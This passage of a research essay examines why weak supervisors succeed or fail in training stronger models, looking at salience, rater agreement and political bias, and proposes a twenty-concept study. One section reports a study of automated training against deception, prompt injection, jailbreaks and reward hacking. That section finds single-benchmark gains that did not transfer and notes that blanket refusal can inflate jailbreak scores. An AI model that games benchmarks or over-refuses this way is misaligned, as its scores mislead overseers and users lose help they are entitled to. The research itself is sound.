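relative confidence = M / (M + P)

None of these methods reached 60%, but even at 60% M would be only 1.5 times P, so the maths scores would typically be about 1.22 (√1.5) times as far from the mean as the political scores.

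Canavan and colleagues note that some methods separated the two datasets by source. A method that gave every maths solution one score and every political statement another would get a relative confidence of 50% without being decisive about any particular claim. The result still counts against using confidence to test whether an answer exists, but it doesn't prove that the model treats political opinions as facts.

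Weak labels could make a student more politically biased than its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor sides with liberals on 60% of contested claims, and the student is choosing between "the liberal claims are true" and "the conservative claims are true", which disagree about every claim. With the numbers from the earlier worked example, each label adds an average of 0.2 × 1.386 = 0.28 nats to the liberal side. After 200 labels, that side leads by an average of 55 nats, and the student would side with liberals almost every time. A student that learned the proportions in the labels would instead give the liberal side a 60% probability. Averaging away errors is what we want when there is a right answer, but here it exaggerates a slight lean.

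One way to make the target definite is to say whose view the label represents, as in "most voters in this country would agree". The other is to add a third label for claims with no settled answer. Canavan and colleagues did this in the supervised methods they used for comparison, giving political claims a target of 0.5 or the word "indeterminate". Recognizing that a question is contested is usually easier than settling it, so a weak supervisor might supply this label fairly reliably.

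Some moral claims, such as that torturing animals for fun is wrong, need neither remedy because almost everyone agrees with them. Ying and colleagues found that probes for factual and ethical truth transferred to each other, so widely shared moral judgements should behave much like facts. The prediction of one-sided answers applies to contested moral judgements.

### Whether a benchmark makes a concept clear

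Many alignment concepts have public benchmarks, which might suggest that they are already well defined. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides a good test of this. In the study, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, hallucination and reward hacking. For each failure, they tried to improve a small model's scores on three to five benchmarks or parts of benchmarks, while the researchers kept another test hidden from the agents. The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten failures. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score.

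When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, by contrast, their gains mostly failed to carry over to other benchmarks. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on its own benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. In a larger trial on jailbreaks, three teams each worked on a different benchmark. Each team made progress on its own benchmark, but the winning methods brought almost no average improvement on benchmarks the teams hadn't seen.

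This is a negative result on Cronbach and Meehl's coaching test, because the score rose but the ability it was supposed to measure did not. Refusing nearly everything is an easily identified rival, since a model can do well on a jailbreak benchmark that way. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones.

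A benchmark therefore shows that a scoring rule has been fixed, but the concept behind the rule may still be vague. Several different benchmarks that improve together are much better evidence, because a shortcut that works on one is less likely to work on all of them. Even then, the concept may be narrower than its name. Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms, and their deception tests cover only the first. They also checked about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before including any benchmark, so reasonable tests already existed for all ten of their failures.

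The researchers also looked for gains outside the benchmarks by having an AI auditor invent new scenarios and rate the model's worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, the model trained with the winning method scored 5.7, and one trained with a mid-ranked method scored 5.4. Improving benchmark scores beyond the middle of the ranking brought no visible further gain in the audit, but the researchers audited only four methods for each of two failures.

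In one experiment resembling weak-to-strong training, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, the early version reached an audit score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Reaching that score with so few examples suggests that training mostly elicited behaviour the model had already learned. But the two models were very close in ability, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

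### When agreement and salience come apart

No published study appears to correlate rater agreement with weak-to-strong recovery across many concepts. The closest studies compare rater agreement with how well a model reproduces people's labels. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), the correlation between the two was 0.61 across six features of rituals, such as synchronous singing. With only six features, a rough 95% interval is −0.40 to 0.95. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers 14 replicated studies. In the seven where people agreed more with each other, their average alpha was 0.61, and most models' agreement with people was between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, agreement among people was 0.28, and the models' agreement with people was between 0.29 and 0.44.

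Part of the relationship between agreement and measured accuracy is arithmetic. Suppose a model classifies 90% of items correctly for each of two concepts, and the test labels are wrong 5% of the time for one and 25% for the other. The formula for noisy test labels then gives a measured accuracy of 86% on the first concept and 70% on the second. Such random noise cancels out of PGR, so agreement could predict a model's measured accuracy without predicting its PGR.

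Concepts with high agreement but low salience, or the reverse, are more informative. *CogToM* (2026), a benchmark about understanding other people's minds, includes tasks on which two experts agreed more than 90% of the time but models averaged only 30% to 80%. On some perception tasks, the experts always agreed and the models scored below 30%. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a study of Icelandic blog comments, human agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.07 for mansplaining to 0.92 for disgust. The AI model usually agreed less with people on concepts where people agreed less with each other, but it also did badly on some concepts that people agreed about.

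Author gender is the opposite case, because people judged it poorly and the model judged it well. This is clearer evidence that salience differs from human accuracy than that it differs from human agreement. If the annotators' errors were independent, 60% accuracy would mean 52% agreement, but shared stereotypes could have made them agree much more often by leading them to the same wrong answers. People could in principle agree perfectly about the sun poems, and a method still failed on them completely, but that method had no labels. Each political statement had two possible labels, and models mostly returned the more salient one, but nobody measured whether raters agreed about one more than the other.

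Chess is the hardest case for the account to explain. The best move is a clear concept, and the students could already play, so the account seems to predict good recovery. But recovery was almost zero with the smallest supervisors. A defender could say that "a move a weak player might make" was also salient, because models learn to imitate players of different strengths. That is plausible, but unless salience is measured beforehand, a similar explanation could be given for any failed prediction.

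### A common cause

Agreement and salience may also rise together because both depend on how much people write about a concept. People write a great deal about concepts they share, such as whether a review is positive, which gives a model many chances to learn the concept and helps people settle on a common meaning. If so, agreement would predict recovery without contributing to it.

For example, suppose agreement correlates at 0.6 with salience, salience correlates at 0.7 with PGR, and agreement has no effect of its own. Agreement will still correlate with PGR at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A developer who saw that figure might pay for better rater training and get cleaner labels, but the student would recover no more of the gap.

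How consistently the training text uses a concept probably matters, as well as how much of the text is about it. The amount alone can't be enough, because people write constantly about politics and agree about very little of it, although they may agree quite well about which side a statement belongs to. Researchers could estimate both for models with public training data, such as Pythia and OLMo, by counting how often a concept's name appears and measuring how similar its uses are.

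### A study of twenty concepts

A direct test would use about twenty concepts, chosen so that agreement and salience are as unrelated as possible. The examples below are guesses, and researchers would assign concepts to groups only after measuring the agreement and salience of each.

| | People mostly agree | People often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| More salient than its rivals | Positive sentiment, correct arithmetic | Author gender, warmth |
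| Less salient than its rivals | Compliance with an unusual house rule | Fit with an unfamiliar literary taste |

All the texts should be about the same length, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples and no link between length and label. The weak supervisors should all be about 75% accurate, which the researchers could arrange by varying how much gold data each one trains on. Flipping correct labels at random would be easier, but students average out random errors so well that this would hide the effect under study. The gold labels should come from a check against facts where possible, and otherwise from a large panel that includes none of the raters.

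Before any student trains on weak labels, the researchers would take five measurements for each concept.

- For agreement, five people rate each text, and some rate the same texts again a week later, which separates differences in taste from lapses.
- For clarity, two teams write instructions for the same concept independently, and the researchers compare the majority labels that result.
- For structure, raters also answer several narrower questions, and the researchers test whether one factor explains the answers and whether a probe trained on one kind of example works on the others.
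- For salience, the researchers compare the target's description length in the untrained student with those of likely rivals, such as length, confident tone and political stance.
- For the direction of the supervisor's errors, they measure its accuracy on the texts where the target and the strongest rival disagree.

Researchers would then publish a predicted ranking of the twenty concepts, train students from at least two model families, and report PGR with the three scores used to calculate it. The account predicts that salient concepts with low agreement will have higher recovery than less salient concepts with high agreement. The opposite result would be strong evidence against the account. If agreement predicts recovery on its own but not once salience is held constant, agreement and recovery probably have a common cause.

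Twenty concepts are enough only if the measurements are reliable. A correlation across twenty points has to exceed about 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level. In the earlier example of attenuation, measurement error reduced a true correlation of 0.7 to 0.34, which this study would detect only about 30% of the time. Raising the reliabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.8 would raise the expected correlation to 0.59 and the chance of detecting it to about 80%. With 1,000 test texts per concept and five raters per text, the study would need 100,000 ratings, plus several training runs for every student.

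The researchers could also intervene on a few of the concepts. Giving raters clearer instructions would raise their agreement without changing the untrained student, and naming the concept in the student's prompt would raise its salience without changing the labels. Comparing how much each intervention changes recovery would show more directly than a correlation whether a developer should spend money on the raters or on the prompt.
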